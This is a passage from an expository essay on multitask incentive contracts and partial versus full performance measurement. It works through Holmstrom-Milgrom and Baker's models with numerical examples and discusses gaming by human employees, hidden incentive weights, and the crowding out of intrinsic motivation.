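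The numerator is the principal's gain on one task minus her loss on the other. Nobody pays the teacher for higher-order thinking, so he teaches it until more would no longer be worth the trouble to him. If he then teaches one more unit of basic skills, teaching higher-order thinking becomes more burdensome by *C*₁₂, so he cuts it by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ to return to that point. The principal therefore gains *B*₁ and loses *B*₂ times that cut. The denominator lowers the rate when the test is noisy, the teacher dislikes risk, or he doesn't respond much to pay.

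If the tasks compete for the teacher's time and energy, *C*₁₂ is positive, and they are *substitutes*. If doing one makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative, and they are *complements*. For example, a teacher who has prepared a lesson on reading a text closely may also have done much of the work for a lesson on criticizing it.

For illustration, suppose the principal can't measure higher-order thinking, and *B*₁, *B*₂, *C*₁₁, *C*₂₂ and *ρ*σ² all equal 1. If the tasks have no effect on each other, the best rate is 0.50. If they are substitutes with *C*₁₂ = 0.5, it falls to about 0.29, because the bonus draws the teacher away from higher-order thinking. If they are complements with *C*₁₂ = −0.5, it rises to about 0.86, because the bonus encourages both tasks.

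The best rate can even be negative, penalizing the measured task, if the neglected task is valuable enough and the two compete strongly enough. But a teacher who could freely lower the scores would do so to avoid the penalty. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that paying nothing for the measured task can then be best, even if the measure is perfect.

The formula depends on how the tasks interact for the agent and has no separate term for whether they complement each other in the principal's benefit. This helps to explain why partial supervision can work in Austin's model. His agent cares about the customer, so the customer's preferences become part of the agent's own. An extra interview makes a referral more useful, so the agent finds referring more satisfying, which partly offsets the competition between the two tasks for his time.

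In the worked example, an agent who starts from flat pay and puts a little more effort into interviewing cuts his effort on referrals by only a third as much. At the starting point, extra effort on either task is worth the same to the customer, so the customer's gain from the interviews is three times the loss on referrals.

### When flat pay is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a much stronger result when they assume that the agent enjoys working up to a certain point and cares only about his total effort, not how he divides it. On flat pay, he works up to that point and is willing to divide his effort however the principal asks.

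Their example is a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If he completely neglects the unmeasured qualities, the job is worth nothing to her. If she pays a fixed fee, she can ask him to divide his effort sensibly between speed and these qualities, and he will. If she adds any bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his effort into speed, and the job becomes worthless. Penalizing speed doesn't help, because he then ignores the schedule and works less than he would have for the fixed fee. The fixed fee is therefore the best of these contracts, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

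Suppose this contractor is happy to do two units of work and the customer has the same preferences as in the worked example. Flat pay would give *V* = 2, and the smallest bonus on one task would reduce *V* to zero. Austin's agent responds less drastically because he wants the customer to be satisfied.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula often gives a positive incentive rate for a measured task even when the principal cannot observe another task. Günther and Grüning therefore read Holmstrom and Milgrom too broadly, as advising against all performance measurement whenever one dimension is unobservable. That advice fits the home contractor, who treats effort on every task as interchangeable and whose unmeasured task is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves point out that treating all tasks as equal substitutes is a simplification that leaves out complements.

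Holmstrom and Milgrom offer some evidence that contracts follow the pattern they predict. Home remodeling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do include them. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can reward speed without sacrificing quality. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design partway through, and this would make a deadline hard to enforce.

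Fast-food chains run similar restaurants under different incentives. A franchisee paid at most 10 percent of sales to the chain and kept the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. Franchisees also benefit from looking after the long-term value of the business. A salaried manager doesn't own that value, so a strong reward for this month's sales could lead him to neglect it. The comparison fits the theory, but it doesn't show what would happen if a chain started paying its managers by sales, which field experiments are better suited to test.

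### Separating the tasks

A principal who can't measure everything has options besides flat pay and a weak bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and those that are hard to measure to another. The principal can then give the first person strong incentives, and expect more effort from him, without drawing effort away from the unmeasured work. She would give the second person weaker incentives.

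At Blau's employment agency, this might have meant paying some staff by the interview and giving others a flat wage to look for vacancies. But interviewers could still have rushed, because the quality of each interview would have gone unmeasured. Holmstrom and Milgrom recognize this limit. A factory worker can always work faster by taking less care, and no manager can make one worker responsible for the speed and another for the care.

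The principal can also remove things that compete for the agent's attention. An office may ban personal telephone calls because a complete ban is easier to enforce than a time limit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such restrictions are most useful when performance is hard to measure and reward. A salesperson on commission has more reason to get back to work than an employee on a fixed wage. Bureaucratic rules that look petty may therefore be a sensible response to poor measures.

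Banning the competing activity helps only if the principal can do without it. She could not have improved Blau's agency by banning interviews, because the agency needed both interviews and vacancies.

### The claim that survives

Even on Austin's own assumptions, partial supervision can leave the customer better off than no supervision. In the worked example, a small bonus on one critical task helps the customer, and Austin allows for such cases.

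His readers disagree partly about the meaning of "dysfunctional". *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* applies the word whenever the agent departs from the customer's preferred mix. By that standard, every partial bonus in the example is dysfunctional, including the one that raises *V* from 2.00 to 2.28. That bonus only distorts the agent's mix, and the customer is still better off. DeMarco and Lister use "dysfunction" to mean that the measure improves while the goal gets worse, which requires a stronger bonus.

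Rewarding an agent strongly enough for only some of the critical tasks leaves the customer worse off than measuring none, if the agent would have done useful work anyway and has a limited capacity for effort.

How large a bonus can get before it does harm depends on the agent. With the customer and the dislike of effort from the original example, the break-even bonus is always about 3.09 times *m*. A bonus of 4 raises *V* from 2.00 to 2.28 if *m* is 4, but lowers it from 1.00 to 0.92 if *m* is 1. The same bonus could therefore improve one interviewer's work and harm a colleague's, even though both held more interviews.

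## Whether measuring everything solves the problem

Austin also claims that the harm disappears once the principal measures every critical dimension and pays for the best mix. The worked example supported this, but it assumed that the principal knew every critical dimension, could measure each one exactly and at no cost, and knew the right rate to pay for each task. It also assumed that the agent could not fake his results.

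A real principal may lack one or more of these advantages. Even if she measures every task, she can pay for the tasks in the wrong proportions.

### Distortion as an angle

In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, the economist George Baker (1992) showed that contracts generally fail to produce the best possible effort when they pay for something other than the principal's real objective, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. His later article, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002), describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001), a survey published in *Management Science* in 2005, gives a simple version of the model.

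The agent puts effort *a*₁ into one task and *a*₂ into another. The value to the principal is *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, but no court could verify it, so she cannot write a contract that pays for it. She can instead pay a bonus *b* per unit of the measure *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. The effort costs the agent *a*₁²/2 + *a*₂²/2.

One more unit of effort on the first task earns him *b* · *g*₁ and costs him *a*₁, so he stops at *a*₁ = *b* · *g*₁. He likewise chooses *a*₂ = *b* · *g*₂. A larger bonus makes him work harder, but he still divides his effort in the ratio of *g*₁ to *g*₂, which the measure sets. A principal with a lopsided measure therefore cannot correct the division by changing the bonus.

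Baker's idea is to picture *f* and *g* as two arrows that start from the same point. Call the angle between them *θ*. If the arrows point the same way, the measure rewards the tasks in exactly the proportions in which they are valuable. If they are at right angles, paying for the measure is useless. The best bonus is

*b* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²),

and it gives a surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, equal to the ideal surplus times cos²*θ*.

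Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable, so *f* = (1, 1). Ideally, the agent would put one unit of effort into each, creating a value of 2 at a cost of 1. The table compares three measures against using no measure.

| Measure | Angle | Best bonus | Effort on each task | Surplus | Surplus if both tasks are critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = (1, 1) | 0° | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *g* = (1, 3) | 26.6° | 0.4 | 0.4 and 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
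| *g* = (1, 0) | 45° | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| None | – | – | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measure (1, 3) covers both tasks but weights the second three times as heavily as the first, and loses a fifth of the surplus. The measure (1, 0) ignores the second task and loses half the surplus.

Partial measurement still beats no measurement here, which seems to contradict Austin. One reason is that the agent has no internal motivation, so he does nothing on flat pay and the bonus can't displace any useful work. Another is that his effort on one task doesn't take away from his effort on another, which, as Gibbons points out, follows from the choice of cost function.

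The tasks are also not critical in Austin's sense. In the last column of the table they are, because the value is 2√(*a*₁*a*₂), as in the earlier example. (The best bonus for the measure (1, 3) is then about 0.35 instead of 0.4.) Partial measurement now achieves nothing. The lopsided measure that covers both tasks does much better, which supports Austin's emphasis on measuring every critical task.

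If the neglected task isn't critical, though, measuring both tasks can produce less surplus than measuring only one. Suppose the first task is three times as valuable as the second, so *f* = (3, 1) and the ideal surplus is 5. The measure (1, 0), which covers only the first task, yields 4.5. The measure (1, 3) covers both but yields only 1.8, because it draws most of the effort into the less valuable task.

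Too large a bonus can make a complete measure worse than no measure. In the table's example, a bonus of 1 is right for the measure (1, 1). With the measure (1, 3), the same bonus would get one unit of effort on the first task and three on the second, producing a value of 4 at a cost of 5.

The model also implies that a common way of choosing measures, by their past correlation with the firm's success, is unreliable. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price may move together simply because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on them still has a reason to neglect the long run. Gibbons therefore judges a measure by whether paying for it induces valuable actions, whatever its correlation with value.

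### Correcting one measure with another

A principal with several imperfect measures can combine them. *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, by Gibbons and Kaplan, says Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie developed this basic model in 1994. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, credits Feltham and Xie with analyzing how combining measures can reduce both distortion and risk. Thiele adds that enough suitable measures can remove the distortion completely.

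If the principal has both the (1, 3) and (1, 0) measures from the table, she can pay one third of a unit for each unit of the first measure and two thirds for each unit of the second. The agent then earns 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 for effort on the first task and 3 × 1/3 = 1 for effort on the second. He divides his effort equally and the surplus is 1, although either measure alone would have distorted his work.

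This works well only if the measures differ enough. Suppose she has (1, 3) and (1, 2) instead. To reward both tasks equally, she must pay 2 for each unit of (1, 2) and deduct 1 for each unit of (1, 3). If both measures contain independent random errors of the same size, the variance of the agent's pay is nine times as large as with the first pair. The deduction also gives him a reason to lower his score on (1, 3) if he can.

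A longer list of indicators is therefore not necessarily better. *Performance Measure Congruity* formally defines balance for a balanced scorecard and proves that a scorecard that meets the definition is aligned with the firm's objective. A firm can't meet such a definition just by adding non-financial measures to its financial ones. It also needs to know what each measure responds to and how much each task is worth.

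Managers may have to work this out among themselves. Gibbons and Kaplan argue that the people who will use a scorecard should help to develop it, even if the resulting measures are worse than those an outsider could supply. They quote Brian Baker, who ran Mobil's American marketing and refining business and believed that a competitor who copied his company's scorecard would not benefit, because the benefits came from the hours of work behind it. This is only one executive's opinion, and Kaplan helped to invent the scorecard method, but the argument fits the model because managers who have debated why they chose a measure are more likely to know when it is misleading.

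Where tasks compete for time, adding a measure also takes effort away from work that was already measured. According to Thiele, teaching improved significantly but research output fell after the business school at the University of Rochester changed its evaluation and reward system in the early 1990s. The school may have been better off, since it had presumably been getting too little teaching before. That depends on the relative value of teaching and research, which can't be determined from the measures alone.

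### What another measure is worth

Gibbons and Kaplan represent the cost of measurement as a sum *k*, which buys either a better measure or an additional one. In the example with two equally valuable tasks, moving from a measure that weights them (1, 0) to complete and correctly weighted measurement is worth 0.5. Moving from a measure that weights them (1, 3) is worth only 0.2, so a principal who already has that measure should not pay more than 0.2 to perfect it.

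The benefit of improving a measure further shrinks quickly as the measure gets better. At an angle of 10 degrees, distortion reduces the surplus by only about 3 percent of the ideal. A sensible principal may therefore stop well before measuring everything. Stopping early is safe as long as the unmeasured dimensions improve the work but none is critical to it.

The principal also has to decide who should do the measuring. Thiele compares a principal who gathers the additional information herself with one who hires a supervisor. The principal can't contract directly for the supervisor's effort, so she has the same incentive problem with the supervisor as with the agent. If the supervisor's evaluations are precise enough, the principal does better to hire a supervisor when the free measures are poor and to invest in measurement herself when they are already fairly good.

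In Thiele's model, complete measurement removes the distortion but doesn't get the agent to work as hard as would be best. The agent has no money, so the principal can't charge him for the job and then pay him the full value of his work. Even with a perfectly aligned measure, her most profitable bonus gets only half the ideal effort, and she makes half the profit she would make if she could contract for effort directly.

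### Noise

Random errors in the measures have not mattered so far because the agent was indifferent to risk. Most employees are not. For a single task, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for teachers' pay simplifies to a rate that Gibbons gives as

*b* = 1 / (1 + *r*σ²*c*″),

where *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the error and *c*″ is how quickly additional effort becomes more unpleasant. If nothing is random, the rate is 1.

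This is a problem for full supervision when the principal can measure some tasks more accurately than others. Suppose again that two tasks are equally valuable, that *c*″ is 1 for each, and that the principal has a separate measure for each. The first measure is exact, while *r*σ² is 3 for the second. The best rates are then 1 and 0.25, so the agent puts four times as much effort into the first task. The surplus is about 0.63 after the principal compensates the agent for his risk.

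If the principal insisted on equal rates to get an even mix, her best choice would be to pay 0.4 for each task, for a surplus of 0.40. Measuring only the first task would give her 0.50. If both tasks are critical, she should measure both, but the best rates are still unequal, at about 0.71 and 0.35. Austin's conclusion that full supervision produces the best mix thus depends on having accurate measures. When the measures are unequally noisy, a principal who has measured everything should still accept some distortion.

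In theory, firms should reduce incentives in response to risk. Researchers usually test this by checking whether incentive pay is lower in more uncertain environments, and *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) notes that they have not found convincing support for it. Noise may matter less in practice than the theory predicts, or firms in uncertain businesses may have other reasons to pay for results.

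Noise also weakens Austin's forcing contract, because an unlucky agent could miss the target and lose his pay after doing the right amount of work. James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that, in theory, a principal can set the target and the penalty so that this almost never happens. But Holmstrom and Milgrom objected in 1987 that the principal would need very precise knowledge of the agent and his work, and that small mistakes could make the contract perform badly.

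An agent who sees his results as they come in can also exploit a target by stopping once he reaches it, since he has no reason to do more that year. Gibbons takes this as a warning about any pay plan in which pay jumps at a threshold. The H.J. Heinz Company, for example, paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying in advance for services they had not yet received, at some cost to the company.

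### Measures that the agent can fake

The Heinz managers mostly found another way to raise a measured result, rather than neglecting an unmeasured task. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, use the word *malfeasance* for actions that bring the agent a reward and the principal no benefit. Their classic example is the Lincoln Electric Company, which paid its typists by the number of keys they struck. One typist spent her lunch break hitting the same key over and over. The extra keystrokes took effort, so she was not shirking, but they were useless to the company.

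In Baker's model, faking is an activity that raises the measure without adding value. Feltham and Xie studied a similar case and called it window dressing. Suppose the measure (1, 1) covers two equally valuable tasks with the right weights. If the agent can also fake, and faking raises the measure as fast as real work does, the best attainable surplus falls from 1 to 0.67. If faking raises the measure twice as fast, the surplus falls to 0.33 and half of the agent's effort goes into faking. A measure that covered only one of the tasks but could not be faked would give 0.50, provided the other task was not critical.

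The employment staff who tore up their interview slips were faking in this sense. Adding a measure of vacancies would not have stopped them, and might have given them another number to manipulate.

Sometimes the false activity harms the customer directly. Sears paid its auto-repair mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized, and the mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work. Gibbons reports that Sears abolished the plan in 1992, after California officials prepared to close its repair business across the state.

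*Performance Measure Properties* (2007) found that firms use implicit rewards, decided after the fact rather than by formula, to deter employees from manipulating the formal measures. This relies on someone noticing the manipulation, which is difficult when employees understand the work better than their manager does.

### Work that resists complete measurement

Austin and Larkey, in Neely, argue that this is the normal situation in *knowledge work*, such as software development, where people create value mainly by thinking and handling ideas. A manager can learn a good deal about how the work is going by watching someone load coal, but much less by watching someone design a database, unless she is an expert too.

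They divide the difficulty into three parts. A principal has to find a number that measures what she cares about, attribute it to the person or group responsible, and judge whether it is good or bad. Each step can fail in software development. Managers often count defects to measure quality, but customers care about whether the program suits their purpose. Developers depend on each other's work, so it may be impossible to tell who contributed what. If nobody has built a similar program before, there is no standard for comparison.

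Experts can also influence what a number means after the event. If a complicated computer error shuts down a factory, perhaps two or three people understand what happened, and they can press for the explanation that suits them. Austin and Larkey conclude that better measures cannot remove such problems, because they come from the whole situation in which measurement takes place.

Knowledge work also makes it harder to list the critical dimensions. People solve new problems, so they often need to put effort into something nobody anticipated, and what is critical can change during the work. A principal who measures every critical dimension at the start of a project might be practicing partial supervision by the end. She might not notice, because her chosen measures would still be improving.

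Incomplete measures can also mislead a firm about whom to hire. The economist Edward Lazear showed that higher piece rates attract better workers, since they gain most from being paid for what they produce. Austin and Larkey reply that "better" here means better at raising the measured result. If the measure is incomplete, the firm may be attracting people who are good at exploiting the measure.

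Austin and Larkey argue from theory and examples, and they don't show how often measures of knowledge work leave out something critical. Some knowledge work may be easier to measure than they suggest. But their argument is a reason not to assume that a complete set of measures exists for a professional's job.

They would rather give the measurements to the workers for their own use, as a sprinter uses a stopwatch. This is fragile too. An interviewee for Austin's book described workers who measured their own processes and posted the results on a wall so that they could improve. A senior executive walked past, circled one group's numbers in red, wrote "great work" and signed his name. The charts came down the next day and never went up again. Even his praise showed that management was judging the numbers.

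### Changing the job instead of the measures

If a principal can't measure a job as it is, she may be able to change it into one she can. She could standardize the work so that the agent has little discretion, or move the hard-to-measure tasks into another job, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested.

Some jobs come close to what full supervision requires. Gibbons mentions a firm that installs car windshields, where output rose after it replaced salaries with piece rates. Existing workers had a stronger incentive to work hard, and the new pay attracted people who expected to do well under it. He treats the firm as an exception because few jobs are so narrowly defined or so easy to monitor.

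A job can also be split only if different people can do its tasks independently. Austin and Larkey (in Neely) warn that when work is collaborative, people can improve their own figures by passing difficulties on to colleagues. If an employment agency divided its work, for example, staff paid for each vacancy they collected could bring in ones that no applicant would want and leave the interviewers to deal with them.

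Standardizing work can make it easier to measure by removing its most useful part. An expert's value lies partly in deciding what needs attention, and a standardized job may leave no room for that decision. Standardization therefore suits routine work better than the work Austin and Larkey describe.

### Letting a supervisor adjust the numbers

A supervisor often knows things about an employee's work that no formal measure records. Lincoln Electric, the company with the typists, also pays factory workers by the piece, but about half of a worker's pay is a bonus that depends on the supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. In principle, a supervisor's judgment could account for what the measures miss, so the firm would not have to measure everything.

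In his dissertation, *Subjective Adjustments to Objective Performance Measures*, Woods (2008) tested whether supervisors use their discretion in this way. He studied one of the world's largest internal audit organizations, which had introduced a bonus plan that let supervisors raise or lower an audit manager's result on each objective measure. Woods combined the organization's records with a survey about the measures, covering 434 measures for 111 managers in 12 divisions. An article under the same main title followed in 2012.

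Supervisors were more likely to adjust a measure if they thought it was incomplete, noisy or hard to verify, as a principal would want. But the adjustments also depended on managers' efforts to influence their supervisors and on the supervisors' personal preferences. And supervisors were no more likely to adjust measures they considered easy to manipulate or poorly aligned with the organization's goals.

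So discretion seems to have compensated for missing dimensions better than for faking or wrong weights. But the study covers only one organization and relies partly on supervisors' opinions of the measures. It explains when supervisors made adjustments, but does not show that the adjustments led the managers to do better work.

A supervisor's opinion of an unmeasured task may also depend on the measured ones. In an experiment, Bol and Smith (2011), *Spillover Effects in Subjective Performance Evaluation*, asked supervisors to rate how well a hypothetical employee handled office administration. They gave higher ratings when an objective measure of the employee's sales was higher, even if they did not think sales were informative about administration. An employee who understood this could neglect administration, concentrate on sales, and still get a reasonable rating for both.

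The employee also has to believe that the supervisor will judge honestly. No court can enforce a promise to reward good cooperation, so the firm usually keeps its word because it values a continuing relationship. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows that better objective measures can weaken this incentive. If the firm could manage well enough with those measures alone, it has less to lose by breaking its promise. In other circumstances, better objective measures make the relationship more valuable, and the firm can then rely more on judgment to cover what the measures leave out.

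### Hiding which task will count

Another way to stop people from concentrating on the best-rewarded parts of a job is to hide which parts will be measured. Schools have long done this with exams, since students who don't know the questions in advance are safest studying the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham recommended the same method in 1830 for selecting civil servants, and critics of England's published hospital targets have proposed something similar.

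Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyze when opacity about incentives works. Their agent has two tasks and finds one easier, but the principal doesn't know which. She values a balance between the two. If she announces fixed rates of pay for each task, the agent puts too much effort into the easier one. She cannot get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks even by offering a choice of contracts.

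Under their alternative, the principal announces two pay schedules, each favoring a different task, and commits to choosing between them at random after the agent has done the work. Suppose an agent has eight hours, and a coin toss will decide whether he earns 10 for each hour on the first task or 10 for each hour on the second. If he spends all eight hours on one task, he earns either 80 or nothing. If he spends four hours on each, he earns 40 for certain. The average is the same, so an agent who dislikes risk will balance his work unless he finds one task much easier. If the principal instead paid 5 an hour for both tasks, the agent would earn 40 however he divided his time, and could spend all of it on the easier one.

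The uncertainty also costs the principal money, because the agent will want more pay for any risk he cannot avoid. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open contract always gets the same total effort with less risk. Hiding the weights is therefore worthwhile only if the better balance is worth more than the added risk. It is never worthwhile if the agent has no private knowledge about which task is easier for him, if he is not risk-averse enough, or if the principal has too little need for balance. It works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task and the measures contain little random error.

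Secrecy helps only if the principal is able to measure both tasks, however, because the agent will ignore a task if he knows that she could never reward it. She might save money by measuring only the task that the coin selects, as an examiner tests only part of the syllabus, but she would still have to know which tasks matter.

If a principal can't measure a task at all, she might instead choose an agent who already cares about it. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) shows that investors who want both profit and social impact can do better with a manager who cares more about impact than they do, because impact is harder to measure. They can then give him strong incentives for profit without causing him to neglect impact. In the example with two equally valuable tasks, an agent who got a satisfaction of 1 from each unit of effort on the second task would need a bonus only on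 the first. He would put one unit of effort into each task and produce the full surplus of 1, even though only the first task was measured.

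## Managing by trust, and why organizations measure anyway

An agent who already cares about the unmeasured part of a job is valuable, but the principal may not be able to find one. She can also try to make her current staff care more, which Austin calls *delegatory management*. She pays a flat wage and spends her money on strengthening the agent's internal motivation instead of measuring his work. Stronger motivation moves him outward along the best-mix path.

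### The price of motivation

Austin's readers have found him clearer about why managing by trust should work than about how to do it. Nehrlich says Austin wants managers to persuade people to do their best, set an example, and be clear about where the work is going. *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* notes his praise for cultures such as Japanese manufacturing, but finds no compelling method in the book for getting people to do more.

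Margit Osterloh and Bruno Frey, in Neely, report that people cooperate more when they can talk to each other, or even just identify each other. People also adopt goals more readily if they helped set them, and care more about work when they can see its results. Shore and Warden (2021), in *AoAD2 Practice*, part of a guide to running software teams, use Austin's term for their advice. They tell managers to make measurements inconsequential, visit the place where the work happens, ask the team, and set goals and guardrails.

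All of this takes time and money, and the result is uncertain. Osterloh and Frey concede that a manager can change pay more easily than she can change what people care about. The employees she motivates may also pursue the wrong goal. Austin and Jody Hoffer Gittell, in Neely, cite the sociologist Philip Selznick's 1949 finding that units with authority over their own work tend to commit to aims that don't serve the whole organization.

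Austin advises the principal to choose between measurement and delegation by working out the most profitable investment in each and comparing the two profits. This rules out the common but unfair comparison of a clumsy bonus with an ideally motivated workforce.

The worked example can illustrate the comparison, again with numbers that are not Austin's. Suppose each unit of *V* earns the principal 10, and she can raise the agent's internal motivation, *m*, from its starting level of 4 at a fixed price per unit. She doesn't cut his wage if he comes to enjoy the work more. On flat pay he provides *V* = √*m*, so she must quadruple *m* to double *V*.

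| What the principal does | *V* | Her gain over leaving things alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 0 |
| Measures one task | 2.22 | 1.6, less the cost of measuring it |
| Measures both tasks | 3.74 | 9.6, less the cost of measuring them |
| Delegates, at 1 per unit of *m* | 5.00 | 9.0 |
| Delegates, at 2 per unit of *m* | 2.50 | 0.5 |

At a price of 1, the principal should raise *m* all the way to 25, and delegation is then better than measuring both tasks if measurement costs more than about 0.6. At a price of 2, she should raise *m* only to 6.25, and delegation is better only if measurement costs more than about 9.1. The choice therefore depends heavily on a price that few managers could estimate.

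Austin says whether it is better to measure or delegate depends on the organization, the task and employees' existing motivation. Measurement suits repetitive work, because the principal can spread the cost of designing good measures over many repetitions and the critical dimensions stay the same. Nehrlich reports that Austin allows that perfect measurement may be possible on something like an assembly line. Delegation suits work that changes constantly, because each change may make the old measures incomplete.

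Delegation is also easier where people identify with the organization, which they do more readily if they expect to stay. Austin thinks consultants lack this attachment. Austin and Pat Larkey argue in Neely that programmers and other knowledge workers are often already well motivated, because they chose their profession for the work. Their manager then mostly has to direct their effort. Austin and Larkey suspect that in such jobs she would gain more by improving people's skills and working conditions than by checking on them.

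### Jobs that suit neither method

For some jobs, neither motivation nor measurement is worth its cost. In the example, a principal should not buy motivation if it costs more than 2.5 per unit. If measuring one task also costs more than 1.6 and measuring both costs more than 9.6, she should settle for the modest amount of good work the agent already does on flat pay.

Neither measurement nor trust might suit a firm that hires contractors for a few months to write an unusual program it needs only once. Good measures would be expensive to design, and the contractors will leave before they have much reason to care about the firm. Austin's twelfth chapter covers cases in which neither method seems advisable, and he discusses software development there.

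In his chapter, Austin considers two ways out of this position. A manager can change the job to make it easier to measure, though standardizing skilled work has drawbacks. Or she can change the work environment to make delegation easier, and here he looks at leadership, closeness among colleagues, and long-term employment. These changes are slow, so a firm that needs one program by the spring will probably have to live with a poor arrangement.

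### Does pay weaken the wish to do good work?

The table treats measurement and delegation as alternatives. Austin thinks they conflict when a principal combines them, for example by adding a small bonus for a well-motivated workforce, because external rewards weaken internal motivation. Psychologists and economists call this *crowding out*. It is very important to his argument because a fairly small drop in *m* cancelled the benefit of a modest bonus in the worked example.

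Austin and Larkey, in Neely, give several reasons why it might happen. A reward can make a worker feel that someone else now controls what he does, or insult him if he would have done the work anyway. Osterloh and Frey compare this to paying a child to do homework. The payment works for a while, but afterwards the child does homework only for money, and in the worst case wants to be paid for mowing the lawn too.

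Austin relied on work by Frey and the psychologist Edward Deci. In Deci's early experiments, students worked on puzzles that most of them enjoyed, and some earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Deci then watched what they did during a break, when they could read magazines or continue with the puzzles. After the payments stopped, the students who had been paid spent less of the break on puzzles than those who had never been paid.

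Frey looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In a survey of a community in central Switzerland, 50.8 percent of residents said they would accept a nuclear waste repository there. When the researchers offered money as compensation, acceptance fell to 24.8 percent. Osterloh and Frey also cite a study of 116 managers at Dutch firms, who worked fewer hours the more closely their superiors controlled them. These findings are suggestive, but neither closely resembles Austin's case. The Swiss residents were answering a question about their town, and the Dutch study concerned personal control by a superior rather than bonuses.

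Osterloh and Frey argue that a reward damages a person's motivation only if he found the task interesting to begin with and experiences the reward as an attempt to control him. A reward that mainly tells him he is good at the job can strengthen his motivation instead. They expect material rewards to do more damage than symbolic ones, and rewards that people see coming to do more damage than surprises. A boss who thanks an employee with flowers may encourage him, unless he suspects that she is using them to get more work out of him.

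Researchers have argued for decades about how large the effect is. In 1996, Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron pooled studies published between 1971 and 1991 and concluded that crowding out was largely a myth. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan answered in 1999 with an analysis of those studies and several newer ones. They looked separately at tasks people found interesting, since boring tasks could hide the effect.

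They measured it mainly as Deci had, by how long people continued with a task once they were free to stop. People who were promised a reward just for taking part scored 0.40 standard deviations below people who were not. The difference was 0.36 for rewards that depended on finishing the task and 0.28 for rewards that depended on doing it well. Praise raised the score by 0.33. By the usual conventions, these are small to moderate effects.

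The 0.28 figure is the most relevant to Austin, because the principal in his model pays for performance. It is the smallest of the three, and rewards for doing well did not significantly reduce how interesting people said they found the task. In their reply, Eisenberger, Cameron and David Pierce argued that a reward for vague or minimal performance makes a task seem trivial, but a reward for meeting a high and specific standard can make it seem important and increase people's interest. Both sides thus accept that some expected, tangible rewards do harm, but they disagree about rewards for good work, the kind most employers would want to use.

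These experiments are also hard to apply to Austin's model because they mostly show what people do after the reward has stopped, while his agent keeps receiving a bonus. A worker might lose interest in unpaid puzzles without caring any less about the customer at work.

In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined 183 studies of motivation and performance from schools, workplaces and sport, with more than 212,000 participants. Internal motivation predicted performance fairly well, with correlations of about 0.21 to 0.45, and it still did so when people also had incentives. But it was a weaker predictor when the incentives depended directly on performance.

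This pattern, which Cerasoli and his colleagues say resembles crowding out, could occur even if nobody's motivation fell. In the worked example, raising *m* from 4 to 9 increases *V* by 1 on flat pay. With a bonus of 20 on both tasks, it increases *V* by only about 0.49, because the agent is already working hard for the bonus. In a study of such agents, motivation would matter less under strong incentives, even though the bonus had not weakened it.

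Their other main finding fits Austin's theory better. When they considered both influences together, incentives were the better predictor of how much people did, and internal motivation was the better predictor of how well they did it. Quantity is usually easier to measure than quality. A principal who pays for quantity would therefore be depending on internal motivation for the part of the work she leaves out. (Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that more motivation would cause better work.)

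Some firms also appear to combine measurement and motivation successfully. In Neely, Austin and Larkey describe Codman & Shurtleff, a division of Johnson & Johnson, which measured intensively but discussed the figures in long meetings. Only the person responsible for meeting a target could change it. Austin and Larkey suggest that this may have kept people from feeling controlled. They also suggest, more pessimistically, that the problems with such systems may not have surfaced yet. That is possible, but one could explain away any successful system this way.

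Research supports the claim that external rewards sometimes reduce internal motivation, mostly when the work is interesting and the reward feels controlling. Austin reportedly thinks rewards usually ruin internal motivation, but the research doesn't show that. Austin and Gittell themselves cite the economist Canice Prendergast, who wrote in 1999 that there was little conclusive evidence that rewards crowd out internal motivation.

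Even a weaker effect would matter under partial supervision, because only internal motivation makes the agent do the unmeasured work. Under full supervision the contract covers everything critical, so a principal who crowds out motivation mainly has to pay for effort she used to get for free.

### Airlines that broke the rules

Austin later took the idea of trust further with Gittell, who had studied how four airlines prepared planes for departure at nine sites. Their chapter, *When it should not work but does* (Neely 2002), begins with three rules that most advocates of measurement would accept: managers should define performance clearly, measure it accurately, and make rewards depend on it. They then describe people who did well by breaking these rules.

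Airlines normally assign every late departure to the group that caused it, such as gate agents, baggage handlers or cabin cleaners. At several of the airlines, this led to long arguments over blame. Employees coded delays as weather or air traffic control when they could. One manager said, half joking, that he had codes for a visit by the Pope and for beetles in the cockpit. At one airline, the last group to touch the plane often got the blame, so people held back from helping when a flight was about to be late.

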